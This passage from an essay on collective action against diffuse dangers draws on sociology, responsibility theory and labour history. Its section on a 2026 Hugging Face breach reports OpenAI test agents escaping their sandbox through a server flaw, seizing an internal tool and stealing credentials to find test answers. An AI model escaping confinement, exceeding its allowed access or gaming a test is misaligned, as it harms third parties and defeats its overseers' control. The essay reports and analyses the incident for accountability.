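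Wilson classified issues by their perceived costs and benefits, so an issue can change category when perceptions change. A rule that requires a few frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models) to guard against loss of control looks like entrepreneurial politics. If the developers persuade people that the rule will make software more expensive for every household, it starts to look majoritarian. A law against copying actors' voices is closer to interest-group politics, because the actors are few, have a lot at stake and already have a union.

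The people who would gain from a new technology can be just as scattered as the people it endangers. Suppose the invented safety rule also delayed a medical treatment worth an average of $300 to each household. The households would lose $30 billion to gain $20 billion, and the rule would be a mistake. But the future patients would not campaign against it, because most of them don't know they will fall ill, and nobody misses a treatment that doesn't exist yet. The companies would oppose the rule for their own reasons, which would happen to help the patients. The same companies could lobby just as hard for a licensing scheme that kept out a cheaper competitor and delayed the treatment by as many years. We therefore can't tell from who is lobbying whether a rule is too strict or too lax.

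### How a few people can start the rest

In a series of papers from 1985 and in *The Critical Mass in Collective Action* (1993), the American sociologists Gerald Marwell and Pamela Oliver argued that Olson had drawn the wrong conclusion about group size. A campaign needs only a critical mass, a minority with enough interest and resources to start the effort or pay for it outright. If the campaign costs the same however many people benefit, a larger population is more likely to contain such a minority.

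Suppose one household in a million is rich and worried enough to give $500,000. A city of 100,000 households probably has none. A country of 100 million has about a hundred, enough to pay for a $50 million campaign. These donors still have to find one another and agree, so Marwell and Oliver gave much attention to social networks. Olson had accepted that unequal groups do better than equal ones, but he thought a member of a really large group hardly ever gained enough to pay for everyone.

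Whether people act also depends on how results grow with effort. When residents telephone the council about a pothole, the first few calls do nearly all the good, so other residents can safely leave it to those callers. A boycott may frighten a company once a hundred thousand people have stopped buying its product, but the first hundred achieve nothing. Early boycotters therefore need some other reason to join, such as principle or friendship. Once enough people have joined for the boycott to start having an effect, each newcomer has a better reason to join than the last.

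In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter made a simple model of this dependence on other people. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before the benefits of acting outweigh the drawbacks for that person, who then acts too. Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Their thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with threshold 0, who will riot whatever the others do, breaks a window, and the person with threshold 1 joins in. Two people are now rioting, so the person with threshold 2 joins them, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

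If one person's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody else is willing to act when only one person has. The riot ends with one participant. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51, yet a reporter would probably describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as peaceful citizens with one troublemaker among them. Granovetter concluded that we cannot predict what a group will do by counting its members' preferences. Opinion polls count preferences in this way, so two countries with identical polls on AI might respond to the same accident quite differently.

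The crowd of 100 is an extreme case because exactly one person has each threshold. A crowd with five people at each low threshold could lose one of them and still grow. The model also assumes that everyone can see the whole square, whereas people mostly see what their friends and colleagues do. *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* describes similar work from the same period by the economist Thomas Schelling, with examples ranging from jaywalking and applause to bank runs and revolutions. Schelling's main finding was that the same people, with the same preferences, may settle at more than one level of participation.

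Granovetter and Olson make opposite assumptions about how people respond to a crowd. In Granovetter's threshold model, a person is more willing to act when more people already are, perhaps because the police can't arrest them all. Olson's free-riding argument implies that a big turnout makes one more person unnecessary, and in a field experiment in Hong Kong, students responded this way to news about a coming protest. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the risk and on how much one more person adds, so a campaigner who announces that thousands are coming may attract people who were afraid to join but lose some who are busy.

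### The "social singularity"

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) applies some of these ideas to AI. A technological singularity is a hypothetical threshold in AI development, such as the point at which AI begins to improve itself very rapidly. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a sudden change in society, caused by people expecting that threshold, that is strong enough to redirect the development, deployment or governance of AI. It could come before the technological singularity and even prevent it. In a bank run, depositors who believe that a bank will fail withdraw their money and so cause it to fail. People who believe that machines are about to take over might instead make their own prediction false.

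Jedlička disputes scenarios in which people gradually lose their influence over the economy, culture and government with little resistance. He argues that disruptive technology has often met organised resistance, from the machine-breaking Luddites of 1811–12 onwards, though he concedes that the direct impact of such revolts was often short-lived. He imagines one bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the AI industry, and another of "anti-AI radicals", who have lost jobs or autonomy to it.

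Jedlička treats the two blocs as equally plausible, but Olson's argument gives us reason to doubt this. The loyalists would have employers, budgets and large individual stakes, while many of the radicals would have lost the workplaces where they might have organised. Jedlička's best reply is that AI threatens highly skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than earlier displaced workers. He mentions the American screenwriters, who bargained and went on strike in 2023 over issues that included AI. But they already had a union and still had work to withhold.

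Jedlička cites Granovetter once, among other research on tipping points, to explain why upheavals are hard to foresee. He doesn't build a threshold model or ask why people would join a revolt when they could leave it to others. His idea of a social singularity is also hard to prove wrong. A reaction counts as one only once it has changed the course of AI, and he allows that unrest might erupt only after a long quiet period, or that a failed uprising might strengthen the existing order. To turn the idea into a forecast, researchers would need to ask people what they would do about AI if ten, ten thousand or a million others had done it first, and then compare their answers with who took part.

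## Whether a danger without a clear culprit can be opposed

Ralph Nader could name General Motors when he campaigned for safer cars, but a family whose house floods in a warming climate cannot trace the flood to one company's carbon dioxide, because the gas came from nearly everywhere. It is easy to confuse who is morally responsible for such a danger with whom people can make demands of. The two can differ, because a government may be able to end a harm it did not cause, and the company that caused it may have gone bankrupt.

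### Who is responsible when many people contribute

In 1980 the American political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands: so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for the outcome. Thompson still wanted to judge each official by what they had contributed and whether they had acted in ignorance or under compulsion. The main objection is that these individual faults may add up to much less than the harm.

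In *Group Responsibility*, the philosopher Christian List (2019) gives the example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a car ferry that sank in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, yet the law held nobody responsible to a degree that matched the deaths. List's solution, developed with Philip Pettit, is to hold the company itself responsible. On their account, a group is an agent if it has beliefs, goals, and the capacity to act on them. Such an agent is fit to be held responsible if it can judge whether its choices are right, has the information to do so, and controls what it chooses. A company can meet these conditions, but a crowd of pedestrians whose chance movements cause a stampede cannot, and List allows that the industrial working class may also be too amorphous.

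Anthony Quinton had objected that groups have beliefs only metaphorically, so calling the working class "determined" just means that most workers are determined. List replies that firms and courts, unlike classes, do meet the conditions for agency. But he concedes that when individuals can't be fully blamed for a disaster, it doesn't follow that a group is to blame for the rest, since the disaster may be bad luck. British legislators eventually agreed with List about cases like the ferry's, and a 2007 law made it possible to convict a company of manslaughter for gross management failures without first finding an individual director guilty.

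Most people exposed to a diffuse danger belong to no such organisation, but Virginia Held argued in 1970 that even strangers can be responsible for failing to act together. Schmid (2016), in *Collective Responsibilities of Random Collections*, retells her best-known case with a stronger attacker. Passengers in a subway car watch a bully beat a defenceless person. Two of them together could stop the beating, but anyone who intervened alone would be in danger, and nobody intervenes. Held thought we would consider the passengers responsible for not acting as a group. She added that in some cases they might be responsible only for failing to form a group that could take the right action, and not for failing to take it. This weaker duty suits diffuse dangers better, because people who fear climate change or AI seldom agree on what to do.

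Held thought that every member of such a collection shares the responsibility, though perhaps unequally. Schmid imagines a passenger who calls the police, begs the others for help and gets no answer. She belongs to the group that failed, but she did nothing wrong. Petersson (2007), in *Collective Omissions and Responsibility*, reports David Copp's more basic objection that a collection can't be at fault for not acting unless it has what it needs to act. Stanley Bates had noticed that Held's groups all had at least an informal way of deciding. Passengers can do this by catching one another's eye, but billions of people who share an atmosphere can't, so Held's argument applies more easily to a profession or a town than to humanity.

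Beck was concerned more with the rules that let polluters off than with bystanders. He used the term "organised irresponsibility" to mean that institutions can acknowledge a harm, and even its source, and still hold nobody to account. In a 1992 essay he described the trial of a lead-crystal factory at Altenstadt in Bavaria. White dust poured from its chimneys, flecks of lead and arsenic fell on the town, and residents had rashes and headaches. The judge offered to drop the charges for a fine of 10,000 marks. Three other glassworks nearby emitted the same pollutants, which counted in the factory's favour, so each additional polluter made it harder to convict any of them.

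Courts and legislatures can change such rules, although Beck makes them sound like a general feature of industrial society. In 1980 the Supreme Court of California heard the case of a woman who had developed a tumour after her mother took DES, a drug meant to prevent miscarriage. She couldn't tell which of many manufacturers had made the pills. The court let her sue companies that together held a substantial share of the market, and made each liable in proportion to its own share.

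Iris Marion Young, an American political philosopher, thought that even a fair search for culprits would miss injustices that arise from ordinary, lawful behaviour. Her main example was the sweatshop. Shoppers look for cheap shirts, retailers press their suppliers, and factory owners who raise wages lose orders. In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), Young argued that everyone who takes part in such a process shares a responsibility to join with others to change it. This responsibility applies to future action and carries no blame, and it is greater for people with more power or privilege. Martha Nussbaum objected in the book's foreword that people who ignore a duty for years must at some point deserve blame. Young's answer is also hard for campaigners to use, because a movement can't realistically strike against everyone who buys shirts.

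### Whom people can make demands of

A movement does not need to settle these disputes if it can find somebody able to grant what it asks. Russia in the 1990s offers some evidence of how much this matters. According to Javeline's *Protest and the Politics of Blame* (2003), employers owed about $10 billion in unpaid wages at the peak of the country's wage crisis and some 70 per cent of the workforce was affected, yet protest was limited. Workers could blame the central government, local authorities or their own managers, each of whom could blame the others.

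*The Role of Blame in Collective Action*, an article Javeline published the same year, uses a nationwide survey of 2,026 adults carried out in 1998, at the height of the crisis. People who named specific culprits or problem-solvers had protested more than people who did not. Organisers' efforts made a bigger difference among those who were vague about whom to blame, which suggests that organisers can partly make up for the lack of a clear culprit by giving people someone to blame.

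A single survey can't show how much of this difference blame produced, because people may also learn whom to blame by joining a protest, and to some extent they did. *What strikes the responsive chord* (Ketelaars, 2016) found that messages blaming a specific person or organisation won more agreement than messages with a more general target. That supports Javeline's argument, although agreeing with a message is much easier than joining a protest. It also matters that Javeline includes those who could solve a problem as well as those who caused it. A Russian teacher might have had no idea who had caused the arrears and still have known that the governor could pay them.

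Researchers can sometimes identify a culprit where people had seen none. In 2014 the American researcher Richard Heede calculated the emissions from the fossil fuel and cement that the largest producers had put on the market since 1854. He traced 63 per cent of all industrial carbon dioxide and methane emitted between 1751 and 2010 to 90 producers. Fifty were investor-owned companies, such as Chevron and ExxonMobil, and the rest were state companies or state industries, such as the Soviet Union's. In 2015 Greenpeace and survivors of typhoons in the Philippines drew on this work when they asked the country's Commission on Human Rights to investigate the big investor-owned producers.

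The usual objection to Heede is that customers burned most of the fuel. He can't answer it with arithmetic, because one could just as well assign the same emissions to countries or motorists. The list of producers is useful because it is short and consists of organisations that can make decisions. But not everyone has leverage over them; a voter in Manila, for example, has little to withhold from a state oil company in another country.

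### The attack on Hugging Face

Only a few companies train the most capable AI models, so some dangers from AI can be traced to a specific company. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks without approval for each step, broke into Hugging Face, a platform that more than 18 million developers use.

OpenAI tested how well its models could hack with their safety guardrails switched off. It confined them to a closed environment whose only internet link was a server that supplied software packages. According to Help Net Security's *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (2026), the models exploited a previously unknown flaw in that server, got out, and stole login credentials from Hugging Face while looking for the answers to the test. They obtained partial solutions to a different test.

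Hugging Face contained the break-in by itself and announced it on 16 July. Its staff had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events without identifying the model. Weil recounts in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?* that they learned whose model it was when OpenAI came forward five days later. If OpenAI had stayed silent, Hugging Face might have had a detailed record of the attack without knowing who was responsible.

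OpenAI later published a technical report. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's disclosures to reconstruct what its staff knew. On 26 May an internal team saw an agent posting on a message board and noticed forbidden internet access. After an alert on 27 June, staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July another alert showed that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of an internal tool, which the agents had been using to exchange messages. OpenAI made partial repairs and restarted the tests on 7 July, and the attack began three days later. About 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. OpenAI confirmed its models' involvement on 20 July but found one version still running on 29 July.

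Hugging Face's co-founder said OpenAI had contacted the company to take responsibility. Nguyen and colleagues list inquiries by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and the attorneys general of several states. On 29 September a public interest law group sued in California for a court order against further unauthorised access (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI said the suit had no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

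Much of the argument has been about the word "rogue". Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher interviewed in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, took it to mean "it's not us to blame, it's the model". Nguyen and colleagues want investigators to ask why managers restarted the tests, because they fear that asking why the model misbehaved will help OpenAI defend itself. List's conditions support them. An AI agent may have goals and act on them, but on List's definition even a thermostat can be said to do that. Animals pursue goals too, and we still ask who let a dog out when it bites someone.

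The law is less clear. Weil points out that if a human employee had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on a test, OpenAI would have been liable however carefully it had hired and trained that person. An AI agent is neither an employee nor a legal person, so a victim has to prove that people at OpenAI were negligent, and OpenAI holds most of the evidence. Weil would prefer strict liability, under which the keeper of a tiger pays for the damage it does however good the cage was. California already bars defendants from arguing that an AI acted on its own, but a victim must still prove that someone was careless. Weil wrote in July, before OpenAI's report came out. The decision to restart on 7 July would probably make negligence easier to prove.

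### Harms that no single company causes

The "polycrisis" that Bales describes has no clear culprit. Bales makes three claims: that AI will cause several kinds of harm, that these will make one another much worse, and that together they could cause or amount to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent dictatorship. Bales assumes that no single power dominates the world, that change is slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI system pursues a goal without limit, so the catastrophe could happen without a dictator at the start or an AI that seeks conquest. Bales claims only that this scenario is plausible enough to study, as NASA studies the ways a mission might fail.

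Blame is hard to divide when harms make each other worse. Suppose criminals use one company's AI model for cyberattacks and another company's to engineer a disease. Either alone would do 10 units of harm, but together they do 50, because hospitals can't treat the sick while their computers are down. Without the first company's model the harm would have been 10, so that company added 40, and the same is true of the second. A court that charged each company for the harm it added would collect 80 for a harm of 50, and each company could truthfully say that most of the harm would not have happened without the other.

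People could still make demands before that happened. They could ask both companies for better safeguards, or ask a health ministry, which did nothing wrong, to make hospitals keep systems that work offline. People would have a harder time finding anyone to petition about job losses caused by competition or the gradual handover of decisions to AI. In those cases, only a government, or several governments together, could change the terms for everyone.

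### Does blaming companies hide the causes?

Those who want to blame the companies can point to past disputes. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, studied 43 of them and found that people were more likely to obtain a remedy when they could trace a documented harm to an identifiable organisation. Within the year, British students got rid of an algorithm that had set their exam grades. Job applicants who accused Workday's screening software of discrimination have had a harder time, because the alleged harm was spread over thousands of applicants and many employers, and Workday said that it only supplied the tool. Companies also blame the machine, as Air Canada did when it argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

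Pi and colleagues chose well-documented cases in which identifiable people made demands of identifiable organisations. Their study therefore can't show how often harms without a clear culprit go undisputed, and it probably understates the problem. Even when there was a clear culprit, opposition did not always succeed. European regulators fined the facial recognition company Clearview AI several times, but it largely avoided paying by arguing that it was outside their jurisdiction.

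The case against concentrating on companies is that the danger comes from the system in which they compete. Young thought that singling out the guilty tends to absolve everyone else who keeps an unjust process going, which here would include investors, customers and governments that want to win a race. Harman's argument about the missiles also applies, since a competitor who stops may lose to one who doesn't. If protesters forced OpenAI to close, its customers could switch to another developer the same day.

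But a company that wanted to go on as before would also cite competition, just as the presence of three neighbouring glassworks helped the factory at Altenstadt. Which side is right depends on whether the harm would continue if the accused company stopped. The attack on Hugging Face would not have happened if OpenAI had halted its tests in June, so blaming OpenAI identifies a decision that somebody could have made differently. If one firm kept its translators, however, its rivals might still replace theirs with AI, so a campaign against a single firm would do little for translators unless it led to a rule for the whole industry. Campaigns against a single culprit can sometimes lead to wider change. Pi and colleagues describe how public interest groups coordinated lawsuits over harm to teenagers from Character.AI's chatbots. When the study was done, the suits were still unresolved, but the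 company had introduced age checks.

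## How industrial workers became a political force

The mill worker has so far been the example of someone whose group became a constituency, but a fair comparison has to include how weak that group was at first. In 1800 an English cotton worker had no legal union and almost certainly no vote, and he might not have thought he had much in common with a tailor or a miner. Workers lost most of their early fights and took about a century to become a force that governments had to bargain with.

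### Marx's reasons for expecting workers to act

In *Manifesto of the Communist Party* (1848), Marx and Engels attributed workers' growing political strength to industrial conditions far more than to workers' courage or ideas. Factories gathered workers in one place, as Marx had noted a year earlier. Machinery was wiping out differences of skill, so people in different trades would end up doing similar work for similarly low pay, and slumps made all their wages uncertain at once. Workers could see who gained from their labour, because the manufacturer openly ran the mill for profit. Railways let workers in different towns keep in touch, and Marx and Engels thought this would help them unite in a few years, when medieval townspeople had needed centuries.

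The *Manifesto* says little about the power to stop production, but this power follows from the same facts. One steam engine drove a whole mill. When the spinners walked out, the machines stood idle while the owner still had to pay interest on them. A peasant who stopped work would have gone hungry without affecting anyone else. But an owner could usually hold out longer than his workers. Cotton workers in Preston stayed out for more than six months in 1853 and 1854, fed by collections from other towns, but went back without the 10 per cent rise they had asked for.

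Marx and Engels wrote that competition among workers kept breaking up their organisations, but that these re-formed stronger than before. They also acknowledged that workers won the law limiting factory work to ten hours a day by taking advantage of divisions among their opponents. The law passed in 1847 with the votes of many landowners, whom the manufacturers had defeated a year earlier over the tariff on imported grain.

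They wrongly predicted that machinery would make all workers alike. In 1900 a skilled engineer still earned far more than the labourer who worked beside him.

### What Thompson found in the trades, the chapels and the prisons

E. P. Thompson argued in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) that the mills alone did not produce the labour movement. In 1833 all British textile mills together employed about 192,000 adults, fewer than the 213,000 people who wove cotton on hand looms. In many towns the movement's ideas and leaders came from shoemakers, weavers, saddlers, printers and building workers. Thompson doubted that factory hands were its core anywhere outside the cotton districts before the late 1840s, except for a few years in the 1830s. So people could organise without working in the same factory, provided they had some other way to meet.

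Working people in Britain had several kinds of organization. Trade clubs collected money to support sick members and pay for funerals. Chapels taught working men to speak in public and keep accounts, although the historian E. P. Thompson thought that Methodism also taught them to obey. In 1792 a shoemaker, Thomas Hardy, helped found the London Corresponding Society, whose members paid a penny a week and met to read and discuss political reform.

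The government's response helped the organisers bring workers and political radicals together. While Britain was at war with revolutionary France, the Combination Acts of 1799 and 1800 banned unions. Thompson points out that the acts served both landowners, who wanted to suppress radical politics, and manufacturers, who wanted to keep wages down. The same magistrate could now try a weaver who wanted more pay and a printer who wanted the vote. The radical publisher Richard Carlile and his shop assistants served more than 200 years in prison between them. Repression doesn't always help organisers. In the mid-1830s, the government, magistrates and employers acted together and broke most of the new unions.

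Thompson quotes an address that a cotton spinner published in Manchester during a strike in 1818. The large employers for miles around had agreed not to hire anyone who had left his last master without being discharged. A spinner was free to quit, the author wrote, "but where must he go?" A shoemaker, by contrast, could find work in any town. The agreement turned a spinner's quarrel with one master into a quarrel with the masters as a group, which made the employers easier to identify as an opponent.

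By 1832, Thompson concluded, most English working people had come to feel that they shared interests opposed to those of their rulers and employers. He thought that class "happens" between people and cannot be deduced from their jobs. *A Flawed Conception of Class* objects to his view that a class exists only if people recognise it. The objection has some force, since if class is defined by what people feel, it is hard to say what the workers who felt nothing had failed to notice. But Thompson accepted that people's work largely determines their experience. On either view, English workers shared conditions for decades before most of them acted on them.

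No one could have predicted the workers' anger from the statistics either. Thompson believed that average living standards rose slightly between 1790 and 1840 while insecurity and exploitation grew worse, so a miner might earn more but be worn out before he was forty.

### From the Chartists to the Social Democrats

| Year | Country | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 1832 | Britain | The Reform Act gives the vote to about one man in five in England and Wales, and leaves out most workers |
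| 1833 | Britain | A factory act bars children under nine from most textile mills and creates four inspectors |
| 1839–48 | Britain | The Chartists, who want the vote for all men, present three petitions. They collect about 1.3 million signatures, then 3.3 million, then 2 million by the House of Commons clerks' count |
| 1867 | Britain | A second Reform Act roughly doubles the electorate, to about 2 million |
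| 1871 | Germany | Men over 25 can vote for the Reichstag, the new national parliament |
| 1878–90 | Germany | A law bans socialist organisations, but the Social Democrats' share of the vote rises from 9 per cent in 1877 to 20 per cent in 1890 |
| 1884 | Britain | A third Reform Act extends the vote to about 60 per cent of men |
| 1912 | Germany | The Social Democrats win 34.8 per cent of the vote and 110 of the 397 seats |
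| 1918 | Britain | All men over 21 and most women over 30 can vote |

Parliament rejected all three Chartist petitions, but five of the Chartists' six demands, including the secret ballot and pay for members of parliament, had become law by 1918. Britain's unions had about 750,000 members in 1888. By 1914, Britain and Germany each had four million union members, according to the encyclopaedia article *Working Class*, though other counts for Germany are nearer three million. Germany's Social Democrats had a million party members.

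Workers did not always win the vote through their own pressure. Circolo Rosselli Milano's *Like Voting Rights Thank a Socialist* credits unions and socialist parties with the spread of the vote. This is largely right for Belgium, where 75,000 people marched through Brussels in August 1890. In Germany, the conservative chancellor Otto von Bismarck introduced the vote for men because he expected loyal peasants to outvote the liberals. The Social Democrats, who were his opponents, later used it too.

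The vote made a great difference, however workers got it. *Rise of Swedish Social Democracy* notes that countries with a restricted franchise elected few or no socialists. *Social Democracy and the Birth of Working-Class Representation in Europe* (2024) finds, from records for England and Wales, Germany and Norway, that workers entered parliament once the barriers were removed, and almost all belonged to socialist parties. But votes counted for less in Germany than the table suggests, because the Reichstag could not dismiss the government.

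### Why workers needed a shared identity and owners did not

Unions and employers' associations both faced the free-rider problem that Olson described. Erik Olin Wright explains in his lecture notes for the University of Wisconsin (2008) that most political sociologists have assumed that all groups face much the same obstacles when they organise. Claus Offe and Helmut Wiesenthal rejected this assumption in "Two Logics of Collective Action" (1980). Jacobin's *Why the Deck Is Stacked Against Workers Under Capitalism* (2025) calls the essay Offe's most significant contribution.

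Their argument begins with what employers and workers each own. Two cotton firms can merge into one company with a single set of accounts and one board, but two spinners cannot merge, because a person's labour can't be separated from the person. A firm has therefore already combined a great deal of capital before it joins any association, whereas a union has to start with individuals.

Owners can also tell what they want more easily than workers can. An owner can compare most choices by their effect on profit. A spinner wants higher pay, but also a secure job, clean air, shorter hours and a foreman who doesn't shout, and there is no common unit for adding these up. Another spinner may rank them differently. Workers therefore have to talk to one another to find out what their common interest is, a process Offe and Wiesenthal called "dialogical".

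An employers' association mostly needs its members' money, but a union needs members who are willing to strike. A spinner who thinks only of herself will compare a month's lost wages with her tiny effect on the result, and go to work. She is more likely to strike if she thinks of herself as a union woman who would be ashamed to cross a picket line. Offe and Wiesenthal concluded that people with little power can organise only if they partly change what they count as their own interest, which owners don't have to do. Owners may not even need to organise, since a government that expects firms to invest less will worry about jobs and taxes before any firm lobbies it.

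The sociologist Wolfgang Streeck later objected that business is more divided than this suggests. Steel makers want high steel prices while car makers want low ones, and in many countries firms have far more separate associations than workers have unions. His objection weakens the claim that owners organise easily, but not the claim that large investors can often do without organisation.

Offe and Wiesenthal also described how success can damage a union. As it grows, its members have less in common, so it relies more on paid officials. The officials look for legal recognition and secure dues, which protect the organisation even when members are no longer ready to strike. In time, the officials may see a strike mainly as a threat to the organisation.

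### The majority that never came

Nineteenth-century socialists expected industry to turn most people into workers, who would then vote for a workers' party. In *Paper Stones* (1986), Adam Przeworski and John Sprague tested this against a century of European elections and found that manual workers in industry, even counted with their families, did not become a lasting majority of any electorate. Raphael de Kadt, reviewing an earlier book by Przeworski, mentions one possible, brief exception, Belgium in 1912.

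A workers' party that wanted to govern needed votes from other classes, but seeking them could lose it workers' votes. Suppose 40 of every 100 voters in a country are manual workers, and a party that speaks only for workers wins 30 of them and nobody else. It then starts to appeal to "the people" and gains 18 clerks, teachers and shopkeepers. But it now talks less about workers as a class, and six of the 30 decide to vote as Catholics or as taxpayers instead. The party has risen from 30 per cent to 42, but it is still short of a majority and no longer represents a single class.

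Przeworski and Sprague tried to measure this loss in real countries. They estimated the largest vote each socialist party could have won by seeking support everywhere, and the vote it would have won by staying as close as possible to the working class. According to *The State & the working Class*, another of Wright's University of Wisconsin lectures, they thought no strategy could avoid the problem because a party limited to workers could not win and a party that sought broader support lost workers.

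The number of workers' votes a party lost by seeking votes elsewhere varied widely between countries. The loss was small in Denmark and Norway, and Przeworski and Sprague thought that strong unions could keep workers' sense of class alive while the party sought other voters. Sweden's Social Democrats made a deal with the farmers' party in 1933 and led nearly every government until 1976. They did not abolish capitalism, the result Przeworski cared about. But in *Social Democracy as a Historical Phenomenon* (1980), he granted that no other force on the left could show such a record of reforms for workers, which is most of what matters to someone who wants a pension or a safety law.

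Przeworski and Sprague's finding suggests that a group's size is of little use to a party until people see themselves as members of the group when they vote. This may also hold for people endangered by a new technology, even though, unlike industrial workers, they are a majority from the start.

### Divisions among workers, and August 1914

Industrial workers were never one group. Britain's engineers formed a national union in 1851 for skilled men who could afford dues of a shilling a week, and few labourers had a lasting union until after the London dock strike of 1889. The engineers' union excluded women until 1943. Women made up most of the members of the cotton weavers' unions, but in 1914 about one British union member in ten was a woman.

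In 1922 white miners near Johannesburg struck when the mine owners planned to give more of their jobs to Black miners at lower wages. On their banner, the strikers called on the workers of the world to unite "for a white South Africa". They had a recognised interest and an opponent, and they used their union and leverage partly against other workers. Polish miners in Germany's Ruhr coalfield founded their own union in 1902.

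The hardest test came in the summer of 1914. Socialist parties across Europe had promised in 1907 to do everything they could to prevent war. In late July 1914, hundreds of thousands of Germans joined the Social Democrats' peace rallies. On 3 August the party's deputies met privately and voted by 78 to 14 to support the government's war loans, and the next day the minority voted with the rest. Most French socialists and most of Britain's Labour Party also backed their governments.

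Historians give several reasons why Germany's Social Democrats did not strike against the war in 1914. Many German workers thought they were defending themselves against Russia, whose government they loathed. The party's leaders feared that the authorities would ban it and seize its newspapers and funds. The party now had an organisation to lose, and in that respect Beck's remark that the labour movement mostly defends its gains was already true in 1914. No national party could safely strike alone, either. If German workers stopped the railways and Russian workers did not, the strike would help the Russian army. Each party might have struck if it had been sure that the others would too, but none could be sure.

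The best-organised workers in the world did not stop a danger that threatened millions of them. This is serious evidence against Harman's hope that workers would one day stop the missiles. It also suggests that workers' leverage over an employer may not give them leverage over a rivalry between states.

### Black lung in West Virginia

Workers have done better against hazards in their own workplace. Early on 20 November 1968, an explosion struck a coal mine near Farmington, West Virginia, with 99 men underground. Twenty-one escaped and 78 died. Ten days later, the company sealed the mine to cut off air to the fires still burning inside. By then, television had shown the smoke to the whole country. Tony Boyle, president of the United Mine Workers union, came to the site and praised the company's record of co-operation on safety.

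The disease miners called black lung killed more slowly than explosions did, but it was killing more miners. Coal dust scars the lungs, and over years the scarring can leave a man unable to climb a flight of stairs. Machines that cut coal continuously from the seam had spread through the mines since the late 1940s, and they produced more fine dust than the older methods. The union had accepted mechanisation in return for better wages and a health fund, although it eliminated hundreds of thousands of jobs. A federal study in the 1960s found signs of the disease in the X-rays of about one in ten working miners and nearly one in five former miners. Yet West Virginia did not let miners claim compensation for it, and company doctors often blamed the breathlessness on asthma or smoking.

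Black lung was in many ways a diffuse danger. It took decades to appear, it had no single moment of injury, and a man who had worked in six mines could not say which had made him ill. Three doctors, Isadore Buff, Donald Rasmussen and Hawey Wells, toured the coalfields that winter to explain the disease. Wells would crumble a slice of a dead miner's lung in front of the audience. The Farmington mine explosion had made people listen, even though it had nothing to do with lung disease. Miners formed a Black Lung Association in January 1969 and raised money for a lawyer to help draft a bill.

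On 18 February the men at one mine in Raleigh County walked out. Within about two weeks some 40,000 miners, nearly every miner in the state, had stopped work. They had no strike pay, their contract did not allow the strike, and the union's leaders wanted them back at work. They made no demands of their employers. Their slogan was "No law, no work", and on 26 February about 2,000 of them marched on the state capitol. The legislature passed a bill on 8 March, and the miners stayed out until the governor signed it three days later.

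The new law, which the miners won in three weeks, made black lung a ground for compensation. It also let the authorities presume that a miner with a disabling lung disease and ten years' exposure to dust had got the disease from his work, unless someone could show otherwise. Beck would later say that power over risk lies in rules like this one, which determine who must prove what.

Congress followed with the Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act, which President Nixon signed on 30 December 1969 despite his objections to the cost of compensation. It required at least four full inspections of every underground mine each year. It limited dust to 3 milligrams per cubic metre of air, falling to 2 milligrams within three years, and provided federal payments to miners completely disabled by the disease. An explosion in Kentucky killed 38 men exactly a year after the signing, but deaths in American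 coal mines fell from 311 in 1968 to 132 in 1973, even as the number of miners rose. The act was probably responsible for much of the decline.

Some of the gains did not last. Black lung became much rarer until the late 1990s, then more common again. In 2018 federal researchers reported that it affected about one in five central Appalachian miners who had worked underground for at least 25 years. By then the union had lost most of its strength there.

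The strike succeeded because the people at risk also dug the coal that power stations and steel works needed. The 40,000 men could withhold it without persuading anyone outside the industry, a power their neighbours who breathed the dust of passing coal trucks did not have. The miners also had to overcome their own union's leaders, as Offe and Wiesenthal might have predicted. They could do so because they already knew one another from the pit and the union local, and could stop work without orders from headquarters. In 1972 they elected Arnold Miller, a miner with black lung who had helped to lead the campaign, to replace Boyle as union president.

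### What workers were given and what they made

Of the four conditions, industrial workers best met the need for an identifiable opponent. They worked for an employer who set their pay and could change it, and no campaigner had to explain who he was. Blacklists and the Combination Acts then made it easier to see employers and the state as one opponent, but only because workers and their newspapers described them that way.

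Workers largely had to build a recognised common interest themselves. Shared conditions made it possible, but the trades Thompson describes took some fifty years to develop it, and it often excluded people of another skill, sex, race or country. In West Virginia, miners had suffered from the same cough for years before a disaster and the work of three doctors led them to treat it as a political issue.

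Factory work only partly explains how workers organised. Working side by side made it easier to call meetings and notice who stayed away, but workers built the clubs, unions and parties themselves, and artisans outside the factories built many of them.

Industrial workers drew structural leverage from stopping work and political leverage from voting. Structural leverage was greatest for workers whom employers could not easily replace, such as skilled engineers, or whose product everyone needed, such as miners. Workers won the vote in Belgium, received it from Bismarck in Germany, and gained it in stages over 86 years in Britain.

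People who share a diffuse danger may be able to copy the advantages that workers made for themselves, though the English example suggests that this could take decades. The workplace also gave workers an opponent they met every day and something that opponent could not do without. People who share a diffuse danger will have to find these elsewhere, unless some of them also do the work that creates the danger.

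## Earlier movements against dangers that threatened everyone

West Virginia's miners could withhold coal by striking, but people who feared nuclear fallout, nuclear war, ozone loss or climate change had no comparable work to stop. They had to look elsewhere for an opponent and for leverage.

| | Nuclear fallout, 1954–63 | Nuclear freeze, 1980–84 | Ozone loss, 1974–90 | Climate change, since 1988 |
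|---|---|---|---|---|
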